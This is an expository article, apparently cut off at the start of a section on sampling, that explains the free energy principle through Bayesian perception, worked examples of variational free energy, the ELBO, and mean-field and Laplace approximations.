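# The free energy principle as a theory of cognition: variational inference, priors and the Bayesian posterior

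## Perception as inference, and why exact inference is hard

The free energy principle is a theory of brain function that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed in the 2000s. It holds that perceiving, learning and acting are all ways of reducing one quantity, variational free energy. Roughly, this quantity adds up how poorly a belief about the world explains sensory input and how far the belief has moved from prior expectations. It comes from a statistical method for approximating Bayesian inference, the use of new evidence to update prior probabilities. The principle builds on the older ideas that perception is a kind of inference and that neither a brain nor a computer can usually carry out this inference exactly.

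### The senses underdetermine their causes

Light from a three-dimensional scene falls on a two-dimensional retina, so many scenes can produce the same image. The Necker cube, for example, is a line drawing of a wire cube that could equally well show either of two cubes facing different ways. People who stare at it see first one and then the other, although the drawing does not change.

Touch has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes an example that Helmholtz, the German physiologist and physicist, gave in 1868. Someone who presses two fingertips on a table, with a grain of sand under each, feels two grains. Someone who holds a single grain between the same two fingertips may have the same sensations in the same two nerves, yet feels one grain. The difference comes from the person's knowledge of where the fingers are.

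In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, Helmholtz concluded that sensations are "signs, not images" of their causes. A sign doesn't have to resemble its object in some respect, as an image does, but the same object under the same conditions must always produce the same sign. Such signs are enough for learning the regularities of the world, but the perceiver has to work out what they stand for, a process Helmholtz had earlier called unconscious inference. He described it as a syllogism. The major premise is a rule left by a long series of past experiences, most of them forgotten as individual events. The minor premise is a new sense impression, and the conclusion is what the person perceives. He compared this to understanding a native language, which an adult does at once without remembering any of the examples that taught it. By 1878 he had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference"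 because followers of the philosopher Schopenhauer used it for an idea he thought obscure and unjustified.

Helmholtz believed that people learn these rules. His rival Ewald Hering held that the capacity to see a single, spatially ordered scene is inborn and merely matures. In modern terms, they disagreed about where a perceiver's prior assumptions come from. The Bayesian account of perception does not settle this question. In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Samuel Gershman (2019) points out that the account makes no specific claims about which assumptions an individual starts with. Its central claim is that new evidence should change beliefs in a particular, consistent way, whatever the starting beliefs.

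Researchers disagree about how much of this ancestry the free energy principle needs. Swanson (2016), in *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant*, draws a line from Kant through Helmholtz to Friston, arguing that all three try to explain how a mind can track causes when it has access only to their effects. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* argues instead that the principle and Helmholtz's account are "conceptually independent". On this reading, the principle describes how an organism stays coupled to its surroundings, and nothing inside the organism has to resemble a scientist testing hypotheses. The disagreement is about interpretation, and both sides can use the same equations.

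### Bayes' rule and a rustle in the dark

In a small example, the inference can be done exactly. Someone lies awake listening to a dark garden, where there is either a cat, with probability 0.2, or only the wind, with probability 0.8. The probability of hearing a rustle is 0.6 if there is a cat and 0.1 if there is only the wind. The listener hears a rustle. What is the probability that there is a cat?

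The observation, o, is the rustle, and the hidden cause, s, is the cat or the wind. The values 0.2 and 0.8 are the prior, p(s), the probability of each cause before any sound is heard. The values 0.6 and 0.1 are the likelihood, p(o|s), the probability of the observation given each cause. They need not add up to one, because each is conditioned on a different cause. The prior and likelihood together make up the generative model, p(o, s) = p(o|s) p(s), which assigns a joint probability to every pairing of a cause with an observation. It is called generative because it can generate data, by drawing a cause from the prior and then an observation from the likelihood for that cause.

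Perception has to run the recipe backwards, from observation to cause. Bayes' rule does this:

p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o), where p(o) = Σ p(o|s) p(s), summed over every cause s.

The result, p(s|o), is the posterior, the probability of each cause given the observation. The denominator, p(o), is the evidence, the total probability of the observation under the model.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a rustle | Joint probability | Posterior |
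|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| Wind | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.20 (the evidence) | 1.0 |

The rustle triples the probability of a cat, from 0.2 to 0.6. A cat is still not certain, because wind was much more probable beforehand and sometimes causes a rustle. Silence would have made a cat less probable. The evidence for silence is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80, so the probability of a cat after silence is 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.1.

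In this literature, surprise is the negative logarithm of the evidence, −ln p(o). For the rustle it is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and for silence it is about 0.22 nats. This differs from the feeling of surprise, since a listener could jump out of bed at a sound that has low surprise because the model rates it as ordinary. Surprise depends on the model as well as the sound, so a listener whose garden is full of cats would assign the same rustle a lower surprise.

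### Why the evidence is out of reach

With two causes, the evidence is a sum of two terms. If the garden may instead contain any of n sources of noise, such as a cat, wind, a hedgehog or a loose gate, each present or absent, then a hidden cause is a combination of sources, such as a cat and a loose gate but nothing else. There are 2^n combinations, so ten sources give 1,024 terms and twenty give about a million. A hundred give about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer adding a billion terms a second would take about 40 trillion years to sum them. Everyday vision surely involves more than a hundred unknowns. When causes vary continuously, as distance and brightness do, the sum becomes an integral with as many dimensions as there are unknowns, and usually no formula solves it.

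The listener can compare two particular combinations without computing the sum, because p(o) cancels and only their joint probabilities matter. The cat is more probable than the wind, by 0.12 to 0.08, whatever the total. But to find the probability that a cat is there, alone or with other causes, the listener must sum over half of the 2^n combinations, and turning the result into a posterior requires the other half too. The posterior also has an exact formula that takes little computation if every relation is linear and all the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). Engineers use this formula in the Kalman filter for tracking moving objects. Natural scenes, where objects hide one another and shadows change apparent colour, seldom meet these conditions.

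Gershman notes that the prior and the likelihood of any one hypothesis are usually easy to compute, but summing their product over all hypotheses is intractable. A system that needs a posterior must therefore approximate it. Monte Carlo methods draw samples of possible causes and treat their frequencies as probabilities. Variational inference, the method behind the free energy principle, picks a manageable distribution q(s), the approximate posterior, and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the true one. Intractability is a good argument that a Bayesian brain would have to approximate, but not that it uses the variational method in particular, so the free energy principle needs other support.

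"As close as possible" calls for a measure of distance between distributions. Variational inference uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for two distributions q and p over the same causes is

KL(q||p) = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s)].

The divergence is the average of ln [q(s) / p(s)] over all causes s, weighted by q(s). It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It can't be negative because ln x is never more than x − 1, so the negative of the divergence, Σ q(s) ln [p(s) / q(s)], is never more than Σ p(s) − Σ q(s) = 1 − 1 = 0.

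Suppose the listener ignores the rustle and keeps the prior, 0.2 for the cat and 0.8 for the wind. With this belief as q and the true posterior as p, the divergence is 0.2 ln (0.2/0.6) + 0.8 ln (0.8/0.4), or about 0.33 nats. With the two swapped it is about 0.38. Because the order matters, mathematicians say "divergence" and reserve "distance" for symmetric measures. The divergence is infinite if q gives any probability to a cause that p rules out, which matters for any method that starts from a prior.

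Measuring directly how far q lies from the posterior would require the posterior, which is intractable. Minimising variational free energy avoids this because free energy depends only on q and the joint probability p(o, s), and the q that minimises it is also the q closest to the posterior.

### From Feynman to Friston

The method of replacing a hard sum with an easier search came from physics. In *Slow Electrons in a Polar Crystal* (1955), Richard Feynman wanted to find the lowest energy of an electron that distorts the crystal lattice around it as it moves. The exact description was a path integral, a sum over every route the electron might take, and it was too hard to evaluate. As Ichmoukhamedov and Tempere explain, Feynman replaced it with a simpler model that he could solve and wrote down an inequality for the free energy. The inequality guarantees that the simple model's estimate is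 never below the true value, so any adjustment to the model that lowers the estimate improves it. The results still agree very well with far more demanding numerical calculations.

In *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr (2026) set this paper beside another from 1955, which introduced predictive coding as a way to compress signals by sending only the part that the receiver could not have predicted. Neuroscientists took up predictive coding in the 1980s, first for the retina. In the 1990s the mathematician David Mumford proposed that higher areas of the cortex send down a reconstruction of what lower areas should be registering, and lower areas send back whatever the reconstruction missed. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a working model of the visual cortex on a similar scheme in 1999.

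Feynman's idea reached the study of learning through computer science. In *The Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995) faced the same explosion of combinations when training a network to model patterns, because in all but the simplest models each pattern can arise in exponentially many ways. They replaced the probability of the data with a lower bound that is easy to compute and trained the network to raise it, which is the same as lowering variational free energy. They named the machine after Helmholtz for his view of perception, though he had also introduced a free energy into thermodynamics. Variational free energy has the same mathematical form as the thermodynamic quantity, but it measures information and has nothing directly to do with heat or metabolism.

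Friston joined the two lines of work. According to Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, the decisive step was Friston's *Learning and inference in the brain* (2003), which showed that variational inference in a model with Gaussian noise produces the error signals of predictive coding. Two years later Friston argued that the cortex's electrical responses to a stimulus are transient expressions of prediction error. By 2006 he and his colleagues were writing about a free energy principle for the brain, and in 2010 he offered it as a framework that might unify several existing brain theories. By then he was also arguing that animals survive only within a narrow range of bodily and environmental states, so on average they must avoid surprising sensations. They cannot compute surprise directly, but free energy is never smaller than surprise, so reducing it limits surprise.

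Writers on the subject often run four claims together:

- The Bayesian brain hypothesis is the claim that brains combine priors with evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes, or nearly so.
- Predictive coding is the claim that predictions travel down a hierarchy of brain areas while prediction errors travel up.
- The free energy principle is the claim that perception, learning and action all minimise variational free energy.
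- Active inference is the extension of that claim to behaviour, in which an organism acts to bring about the sensations its model predicts and chooses plans by the free energy it expects from them.

A person can accept one of these ideas and reject the others. A brain that estimated the posterior by sampling would be Bayesian but might not compute prediction errors at all, and speech codecs use predictive coding but are not models of the brain. The free energy principle does not imply predictive coding either. Gershman shows that deriving predictive coding from it also requires a hierarchical generative model, an approximate posterior of a restricted Gaussian form and a particular procedure for reducing free energy. A failure to find prediction errors in the cortex could therefore mean only that one of these extra assumptions is wrong.

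## The free energy objective and its two terms

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation. Computing it takes the observation o, a generative model p(o, s) and the belief q(s) that the system currently holds:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)], summed over every cause s.

This formula is not a KL divergence, though it has the same form, because with o fixed, p(o, s) is not a probability distribution over causes. For the rustle, its values are 0.12 for the cat and 0.08 for the wind, which add up to 0.20, the evidence, instead of 1. So F depends on the evidence even though p(o) does not appear in the formula.

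### Deriving the bound on surprise

The exact relation between F and the evidence takes four lines. The logarithm of the evidence does not depend on s, and the probabilities in q add up to one, so averaging it under q leaves it unchanged:

ln p(o) = Σ q(s) ln p(o).

The joint probability p(o, s) equals p(s|o) p(o), so p(o) equals p(o, s) / p(s|o):

ln p(o) = Σ q(s) ln [p(o, s) / p(s|o)].

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by q(s) and splitting the logarithm gives

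ln p(o) = Σ q(s) ln [p(o, s) / q(s)] + Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s|o)].

The left-hand sum is −F and the right-hand sum is a KL divergence, so

ln p(o) = −F + KL(q||p(s|o)).

Vafaii and Yates (2026) remark in *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* that the algebra amounts to multiplying by one twice. It works for any q that gives no probability to causes the posterior rules out.

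Rearranging the identity gives F = −ln p(o) + KL(q||p(s|o)). The divergence is never negative, so F is at least as large as the surprise, −ln p(o), and equals it only when q is the exact posterior. Textbooks often derive the same bound from Jensen's inequality, but that derivation does not give the size of the gap. The identity shows that the gap is exactly the divergence of q from the posterior.

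The surprise depends on the observation and the model, not on q. If the listener changes only q, the surprise of the rustle stays at 1.609 nats and any fall in F is an equal fall in the divergence. A system that cannot compute the posterior can therefore still move its belief closer to it by lowering F. But it cannot determine from F alone how far its belief still is from the posterior, because an F of 1.7 could mean a perfect belief about a rather improbable sound or a poor belief about an ordinary one.

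Gershman points out that F is itself a sum over every cause, so in a garden with a hundred possible sources of noise it has as many terms as the evidence. But F is an average under q, which the system chooses, so the system can estimate F by drawing a few causes from q, computing ln [q(s) / p(o, s)] for each and taking the mean. The evidence is also an average, of the likelihood under the prior, but causes drawn from the prior mostly explain a given sound badly, so a small sample would usually miss the few that explain it well. *Brain-like variational inference* (Vafaii, Galor and Yates, 2025) estimates the reconstruction part of F in its simulations from a single draw at a time. Gershman adds that practical applications also restrict q to simple distributions, which makes the sum manageable but loses some accuracy.

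The system can average over q, which also explains why the objective uses KL(q||p(s|o)). The opposite order, KL(p(s|o)||q), would average over the posterior, which nobody can compute. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) gives this reason for preferring the first order.

### Three ways to write it

Replacing p(o, s) with p(o|s) p(s) in the definition splits F into the two terms that most descriptions of the principle start from:

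F = Σ q(s) [−ln p(o|s)] + KL(q||p(s)).

The sum is the reconstruction term, which is high when the causes that the belief favours would rarely produce the observation. The KL penalty, KL(q||p(s)), measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. This is the form to calculate with, because the model supplies the prior and the likelihood directly. Writers on active inference usually call the KL penalty "complexity" and the negative of the reconstruction term "accuracy", so F is complexity minus accuracy. Kenny instead calls the reconstruction term itself "accuracy", so a higher number means a worse explanation.

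The identity from the derivation is a second way of writing the same quantity:

F = −ln p(o) + KL(q||p(s|o)).

This decomposition is useful in proofs, where it shows what lowering F achieves, but not for calculation, since both of its terms require the evidence.

A third version splits the logarithm in the definition differently:

F = Σ q(s) [−ln p(o, s)] − H[q], where H[q] = −Σ q(s) ln q(s).

H[q] is the entropy of the belief, which is high when the belief spreads its probability widely. Physicists associate improbable states with high energy, so −ln p(o, s) can be treated as the energy of a cause, and the formula becomes average energy minus entropy. Helmholtz's free energy in thermodynamics has the same form, which, according to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), "licences the name free energy". Without the entropy term, the best belief would always put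 all its probability on the single most probable cause. The term measures uncertainty about the outside world, not disorder in the brain. According to the same paper, minimising F increases the entropy of the belief while usually reducing the entropy of the system's internal states.

The entropy term lowers free energy more when a belief is vaguer. Hinton and Zemel (1993) arrived at this reduction in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* by measuring the length of a message. They wanted to train a network that encodes an input and then reconstructs it, and they asked how much information it takes to describe both the code and the reconstruction errors.

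The rustle is a small example of their problem. Suppose a sender reports it by naming a cause and then the sound, to a receiver who has the same generative model. Naming the cat takes −ln 0.2 = 1.609 nats, because cats are rare, and naming the rustle once the receiver knows about the cat takes −ln 0.6 = 0.511, for a total of 2.120. Naming the wind instead takes 0.223 + 2.303 = 2.526. Always naming the cat is shorter than always naming the wind, but the sender can do better still by letting some other message, one that also has to reach the receiver, determine the choice between them. The receiver can then recover part of that other message from the choice, so that part doesn't have to be sent separately. If the choice falls on the cat 60% of the time, the average length rises to 2.282 nats, but the choice also conveys 0.673 nats of the other message. The net length is 1.609 nats, which is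 the surprise. Hinton and Zemel showed that random choice of this kind, with the right probabilities, minimises the net length in general.

### The free energy of a rustle

The table gives these quantities, in nats, for three beliefs the listener could hold after the rustle: the unchanged prior, the exact posterior, and near certainty that there is a cat in the garden.

| | q(cat) = 0.2 (prior) | q(cat) = 0.6 (posterior) | q(cat) = 0.9 |
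|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction term | 1.944 | 1.228 | 0.690 |
| KL penalty (divergence from the prior) | 0 | 0.382 | 1.146 |
| **Free energy, F** | **1.944** | **1.609** | **1.836** |
| Surprise | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| Divergence from the posterior | 0.335 | 0 | 0.226 |
| Average energy | 2.445 | 2.282 | 2.161 |
| Entropy of the belief | 0.500 | 0.673 | 0.325 |

F can be calculated in three ways, as the sum of the first two rows, as the surprise plus the divergence from the posterior, or as the average energy minus the entropy. Some of these results are off by 0.001 because of rounding. The reconstruction term for the middle column is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 1.228.

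The belief that reconstructs the rustle best does not have the lowest F. Raising the probability of the cat from 0.2 to 0.6 improves the reconstruction term by 0.717 nats and adds only 0.382 to the penalty, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 improves reconstruction by 0.538 and adds 0.764. A listener who becomes certain of the cat gets the best possible reconstruction term, 0.511, but an F of 2.120, which is worse than ignoring the sound. The posterior has the lowest F in the table. Its F equals the surprise, and because F can never go below the surprise, no belief can have a lower F.

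The table also contains two different KL divergences. As the belief moves from the prior to the posterior, its divergence from the prior rises from 0 to 0.382, while its divergence from the posterior falls from 0.335 to 0. "Minimising the KL" could therefore refer to either. Vafaii and Yates reserve "KL term" for the divergence from the prior, which is zero at the best belief only if the observation was uninformative.

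Kenny derives both decompositions of F from a single KL divergence. The generative model covers four possibilities: a cat or the wind, each with a rustle or with silence. A listener who has heard the rustle gives silence a probability of zero and divides the probability between the cat and the wind according to q. F is the KL divergence between this belief and the full model. Splitting this divergence by cause first gives the KL penalty plus the reconstruction term, and splitting it by observation first gives the surprise plus the divergence from the posterior. F therefore can't be negative when observations are discrete, though it can be when they are continuous, because a probability density may exceed one.

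### Changing the belief and changing the model

So far only q has changed, but F also depends on the observation and on the model's parameters, which in the garden example are the prior probability of a cat and the two likelihoods. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) gives the usual account of how an organism lowers F, in which perception changes its beliefs, learning changes its model's parameters, and action changes the world.

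Perception can only close the gap. Even after the best possible update, the rustle is as improbable under the listener's model as it was before, so F can fall no lower than 1.609.

Learning can lower F further by adjusting the prior. Suppose the listener holds q(cat) at 0.6. The reconstruction term does not depend on the prior, so the best prior is 0.6, which reduces the KL penalty to zero and F to 1.228. The probability of a rustle is now 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, and the surprise has fallen from 1.609 to 0.916. The posterior probability of a cat has risen to 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9, so a second round of perception updates q(cat) to 0.9 and lowers F to 0.916 as well. Alternating perception and learning in this way is the expectation–maximisation algorithm.

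Repeating it on the same rustle would push the prior towards 1 and convince the listener, from one sound, that the garden always contains a cat. Learning therefore has to add up F over many observations. If the garden rustles on 30% of nights, a prior of 0.2 makes the listener expect rustles on only 20% of them, and the average surprise is 0.639 nats a night. A prior of 0.4 matches the true frequency and lowers the average to 0.611. No other setting of the parameters does better, because 0.611 nats is the entropy of the nightly sounds themselves. The listener could lower the average further only by making the garden more predictable, for example by keeping the cat indoors. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) makes the general point that surprise itself can change once an agent's actions select which observations it receives.

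A fall in F during learning guarantees a fall in surprise only if q was the exact posterior beforehand. In that case F started equal to the surprise, and because F is never below the surprise, the surprise must have fallen too. With an approximate q, learning can lower F partly by changing the model to suit the approximation. For example, a listener whose beliefs always treat the cat and the loose gate as independent may move towards a model in which they are independent, even if cats keep knocking the gate open.

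The line between perception and learning is also less sharp than the example suggests. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) treat the parameters as further unknowns, over which the agent also holds an approximate posterior. Learning is then a slower kind of inference that uses free energy accumulated over time. What the listener learns from tonight's rustle makes tomorrow's less surprising.

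### The same objective in machine learning

Machine learning uses the same quantity with the sign reversed. Because −F never exceeds the logarithm of the evidence, engineers call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and maximize it instead of minimizing F. Vafaii and colleagues stress that the ELBO is exactly equal to −F.

The best-known use of the free energy objective is the variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an input such as an image and produces q, a distribution over hidden variables. The decoder takes values of those variables and produces a likelihood for the image. Training adjusts both networks to lower F over a large collection of images, so it improves the beliefs and the model at the same time. If the likelihood is Gaussian with a fixed variance, the reconstruction term is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction,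 up to scaling and a constant. This is why many engineers think of the loss as "reconstruction error plus a penalty" without connecting it to the brain.

We can't learn much about the brain from the shared objective alone. Vafaii and colleagues note that researchers have usually found effective methods first and recognised them as free energy minimisation later. That happened with predictive coding, which Rao and Ballard proposed as a way to reduce prediction errors, and with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The variational autoencoder is good evidence that a system can learn a useful model by minimising F, but much weaker evidence that neurons do so, since quite different mechanisms can minimise the same function.

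### Nats, not joules

F is an information measure. A student working by hand and a computer in a data centre would both calculate F as 1.609 nats for the best belief about the rustle, though one might use thousands of times as much energy as the other.

The literature has not always kept variational and thermodynamic free energy distinct. Friston and colleagues warned against confusing them in 2009, but in the sentence just before, they used the tendency of open systems to reduce their free energy as an explanation of how organisms resist the second law of thermodynamics. Kenny complains that Friston's early writings frequently conflate the two and that this has confused many readers. Kenny also explores the analogy, treating the divergence of a neural population from equilibrium as energy that it gives off as heat, but calls that discussion speculative and does not use it in the rest of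 the paper. Connecting nats to metabolism takes extra assumptions about how neurons encode beliefs. Vafaii and Yates, for example, assume Poisson-distributed spike counts to tie the KL penalty to baseline firing rates.

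## Which belief minimises free energy

The bound on surprise shows that no belief has a lower free energy than the posterior, but that argument starts from the posterior. Minimising F directly gives the same answer without assuming Bayes' rule. The same short calculation also gives the best belief for a system that weights its prior differently or can hold only certain kinds of belief.

### Minimising over every possible belief

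A belief assigns a number q(s) to each cause, and the numbers must add up to one. Lagrange's method handles this constraint by adding a multiple, λ, of the amount by which the numbers miss it:

L = Σ q(s) ln q(s) − Σ q(s) ln p(o, s) + λ [Σ q(s) − 1].

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each q(s) is zero:

ln q(s) + 1 − ln p(o, s) + λ = 0, so q(s) = p(o, s) e^(−1−λ).

The factor e^(−1−λ) is the same for every cause. The joint probabilities add up to p(o), so the beliefs add up to one only if this factor is 1/p(o). The best belief is therefore

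q*(s) = p(o, s) / p(o),

which is the exact posterior. For the rustle it gives the cat 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

There is only one such minimum because F is convex in q, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. The second derivative of q ln q is 1/q, which is always positive, and the rest of F is linear in q, so it adds no curvature. For example, a listener who gives the cat a probability of 0.2 has an F of 1.944, and one who gives it 0.9 has an F of 1.836. The average is 1.890, but a listener halfway between them, at 0.55, has an F of only 1.615. The minimum cannot lie at the edge, where some possible cause has a q of zero, because the slope of q ln q is infinitely steep there and moving a little probability onto that cause always lowers F. A system that can hold any belief and always moves downhill will therefore reach the posterior from any starting belief that gives every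 possible cause some probability.

Kenny derives the same result from the single KL divergence that yields both decompositions of F. Among all joint beliefs that rule out silence, the posterior is closest to the generative model, so Bayes' rule makes the smallest change to the model that is consistent with the observation.

### Changing the weight of the KL penalty

Free energy gives its two terms equal weight. Some models do not. Vafaii and colleagues, for example, multiply the KL penalty in their spiking network by a positive factor that trades the cost of the code against the accuracy of the reconstruction. With a factor b on the penalty, the condition for the minimum becomes

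−ln p(o|s) + b [ln q(s) + 1 − ln p(s)] + λ = 0,

and solving for q gives

q(s) ∝ p(s) p(o|s)^(1/b),

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". The prior enters as usual, but the likelihood counts 1/b times. With b = 2, the rustle counts as half an observation. The cat gets a weight of 0.2 × √0.6 = 0.155 and the wind 0.8 × √0.1 = 0.253, so q(cat) is about 0.38, which is more cautious than the correct 0.6. With b = 0.5 the listener reacts as if to two independent rustles. The weights are 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and q(cat) is 0.9. As b grows, the belief approaches the prior. As b shrinks towards zero, it settles on whichever cause has the highest likelihood, however improbable that cause was beforehand.

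An overconfident listener of this kind is hard to tell from a rational one with a different model. With b = 0.5, the listener gives the cat a probability of 0.9 after a rustle and 0.047 after silence. An exact Bayesian with the same prior would give the same two probabilities if they thought a cat causes a rustle 81% of the time and the wind only 2.2%. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need a separate measure of the likelihoods the listener assumes.

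### Beliefs made of independent parts

An unrestricted belief about a hundred possible sources of noise requires a probability for each of 2^100 combinations, but a listener who treats the sources as independent needs only a hundred numbers. A restriction like this defines a variational family, the set of distributions from which q may come. Gershman points out that if the posterior belongs to the family, minimising F still finds it exactly. If it doesn't, the best available q differs from the posterior in a systematic way that depends on the family.

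The most widely used restriction, the mean-field approximation, makes q a product of separate factors, q(s) = q₁(s₁) q₂(s₂) and so on, one for each unknown or group of unknowns. To find the best factor qᵢ, hold all the others fixed. The part of F that still varies is

Σ qᵢ(sᵢ) ln qᵢ(sᵢ) − Σ qᵢ(sᵢ) A(sᵢ),

where A(sᵢ) is the average of ln p(o, s) over all the other factors. This has the same form as the original problem, with A(sᵢ) in place of ln p(o, s), so it has the same kind of solution:

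ln qᵢ(sᵢ) = A(sᵢ) + constant.

Each factor depends on the others through A, so the system has to update them in turn and repeat until nothing changes. Kenny notes that each update either lowers the divergence from the posterior or leaves it unchanged, and that the system never has to calculate the divergence.

Suppose a perceiver has to judge an object's size, s₁, and its distance, s₂, both measured as departures from the most probable value. A large object far away looks much like a small one nearby, so the two are correlated. Let the posterior be Gaussian, with a variance of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.8. Its logarithm is

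−(s₁² − 1.6 s₁s₂ + s₂²) / 0.72 + constant.

To update the belief about size, average this over the belief about distance, whose mean is m₂:

−(s₁² − 1.6 m₂s₁) / 0.72 + constant.

That is the logarithm of a Gaussian with mean 0.8m₂ and variance 0.36. The update for distance has the same form, so each full round multiplies any error in the means by 0.64, and after ten rounds about 1% of it remains. The means become correct, but both variances are 0.36 instead of 1. The perceiver's belief about size would have this variance if they knew the distance exactly, and since they don't, they are too confident. At a correlation of 0.99 the mean-field variance would be only 0.02.

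### Why the belief is too narrow

The belief is narrow because of the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. KL(q||p(s|o)) averages ln [q(s) / p(s|o)] under q, so it rises sharply when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none. Ignoring places where the posterior has plenty adds almost nothing, because q is close to zero there and those places hardly count in the average. The posterior for size and distance is a long, thin ridge. An independent belief with variances of 1 would extend past both sides of the ridge, and its free energy would be 1.27 nats above the surprise. The narrow belief stays on the ridge, and its free energy is only 0.51 nats above the surprise.

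The opposite order, KL(p(s|o)||q), averages under the posterior and so penalises a belief for missing anything that is possible under the posterior. In *Constraining Bridges Between Levels of Analysis*, Sanborn and Silva (2013) prove that the best independent belief by this measure has the correct probabilities for each unknown taken alone. For size and distance, it would have the correct variances of 1 and lose only the correlation.

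If the posterior has two separate peaks, minimising F can leave one of them out. Suppose the listener hears a crash that a cat or a loose gate would explain equally well. Both are unusual, and crashes almost never happen without one of them. The posterior gives 0.48 to the cat alone, 0.48 to the gate alone, 0.02 to both and 0.02 to neither, so the probability that there is a cat is 0.5. Here the mean-field rule becomes

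ln [q(cat) / (1 − q(cat))] = (1 − 2q(gate)) ln 24,

and the same holds with cat and gate exchanged. A listener who starts by giving the gate 0.4 updates the cat to 0.65, then the gate to 0.27, the cat to 0.81 and the gate to 0.12, and ends up at 0.94 for the cat and 0.06 for the gate. Starting with 0.6 for the gate leads to the mirror image, near certainty about the gate. Even-handedness, 0.5 for each, also satisfies the rule, but its divergence from the posterior is 0.94 nats, against 0.64 for either one-sided belief, because it gives a quarter of its probability to "both" and another quarter to "neither".

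F is therefore no longer guaranteed to have a single minimum. It is still bowl-shaped over all beliefs, but the independent beliefs form a curved surface within that space, and F can have several low points along it. Kenny warns that the procedure may stop at a local minimum and may need careful initialisation. The procedure also has to update the factors one at a time. If the listener started at 0.4 for each and updated both beliefs at once, the beliefs would end up swinging together between about 0.94 and 0.06 and never settle.

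### Gaussian beliefs and the Laplace approximation

When causes vary continuously, a common choice is to make q a Gaussian and adjust its mean and covariance. Gershman gives the usual justification that the posterior is approximately Gaussian around its peak when there is plenty of data for each unknown. A mixture of Gaussians can represent a posterior with more than one peak.

Even when q is Gaussian, F contains an average of ln p(o, s), and for most nonlinear models no formula gives that average. The Laplace approximation replaces ln p(o, s) with a quadratic that has the same height, slope and curvature at the peak. Gershman's textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* shows that the best mean is then the posterior's mode, its most probable value, and the best covariance is the inverse of the curvature there. A sharper peak therefore gives a more confident belief.

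Gershman stresses that a system using the Laplace approximation minimises a stand-in for F rather than F itself, with no guarantee that the answer is sensible or that the procedure converges. A one-dimensional example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose the garden produces rustles at some average rate per minute, the listener's prior for the rate is exponential with a mean of 1, and two rustles arrive in the first minute. The exact posterior is lopsided, with a mode of 1, a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which assigns about 8% of its probability to negative rates. The posterior rules out negative rates, so the true free energy of this belief is infinite. The Laplace version of F is 2.12 nats, only slightly above the surprise of 2.08, which wrongly suggests that the approximation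 is good.

The answer also depends on how the model represents the unknown rate. If the listener reasons about the logarithm of the rate, the peak moves to a rate of 1.5 and the approximate belief gives no probability to negative rates. The free energy computed with the Laplace approximation is not always an upper bound on surprise. If the log posterior falls away from its peak faster than the quadratic curve, the approximation overestimates the evidence, and the computed free energy is lower than the surprise.

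Inverting the curvature for many unknowns at once takes a lot of computation, so models of the brain usually combine the Laplace approximation with the mean-field assumption, and predictive coding relies on this combination. The belief then has one mean and one variance for each unknown. For size and distance, the variance is again 0.36.

### Solving each case or learning the answers

Every method so far uses iterative inference, which starts afresh with each observation and improves q step by step. Amortised inference instead trains a network, such as the encoder of a variational autoencoder, to map an observation to a belief in one step. It is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses.

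In the garden, an amortised listener would have learned two answers, 0.6 after a rustle and 0.1 after silence. It can give these instantly, and they are correct as long as the garden stays the same. If the neighbours move away with their cat and the prior for a cat falls to 0.02, an iterative listener who knows about the move calculates a new answer of 0.11 after a rustle, while the amortised listener keeps answering 0.6 until further training changes the mapping. A trained network also adds its own errors to those of the variational family, because it uses the same connections for every possible input.

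Vafaii and colleagues compared iterative and amortised inference in networks that reconstruct images. Their iterative spiking network achieved the best balance between accurate reconstruction and sparse activity, with 25 times fewer parameters than amortised networks. It also handled unfamiliar kinds of images better than networks that combined the two methods. They note that neuroscientists have traditionally preferred iterative models, which fit the recurrent connections of the cortex, though they cite work by Gershman and Noah Goodman as a counterpoint. Iterative inference is therefore a good way to build an image model, but a brain could still use both methods, with a slower process correcting a fast learned guess.

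### Sampling

The main alternative to variational inference is Monte Carlo sampling. One such method, Gibbs sampling, redraws one unknown at a time from its distribution given the current values of the others. Each redraw needs only a ratio of joint probabilities, in which the evidence cancels.

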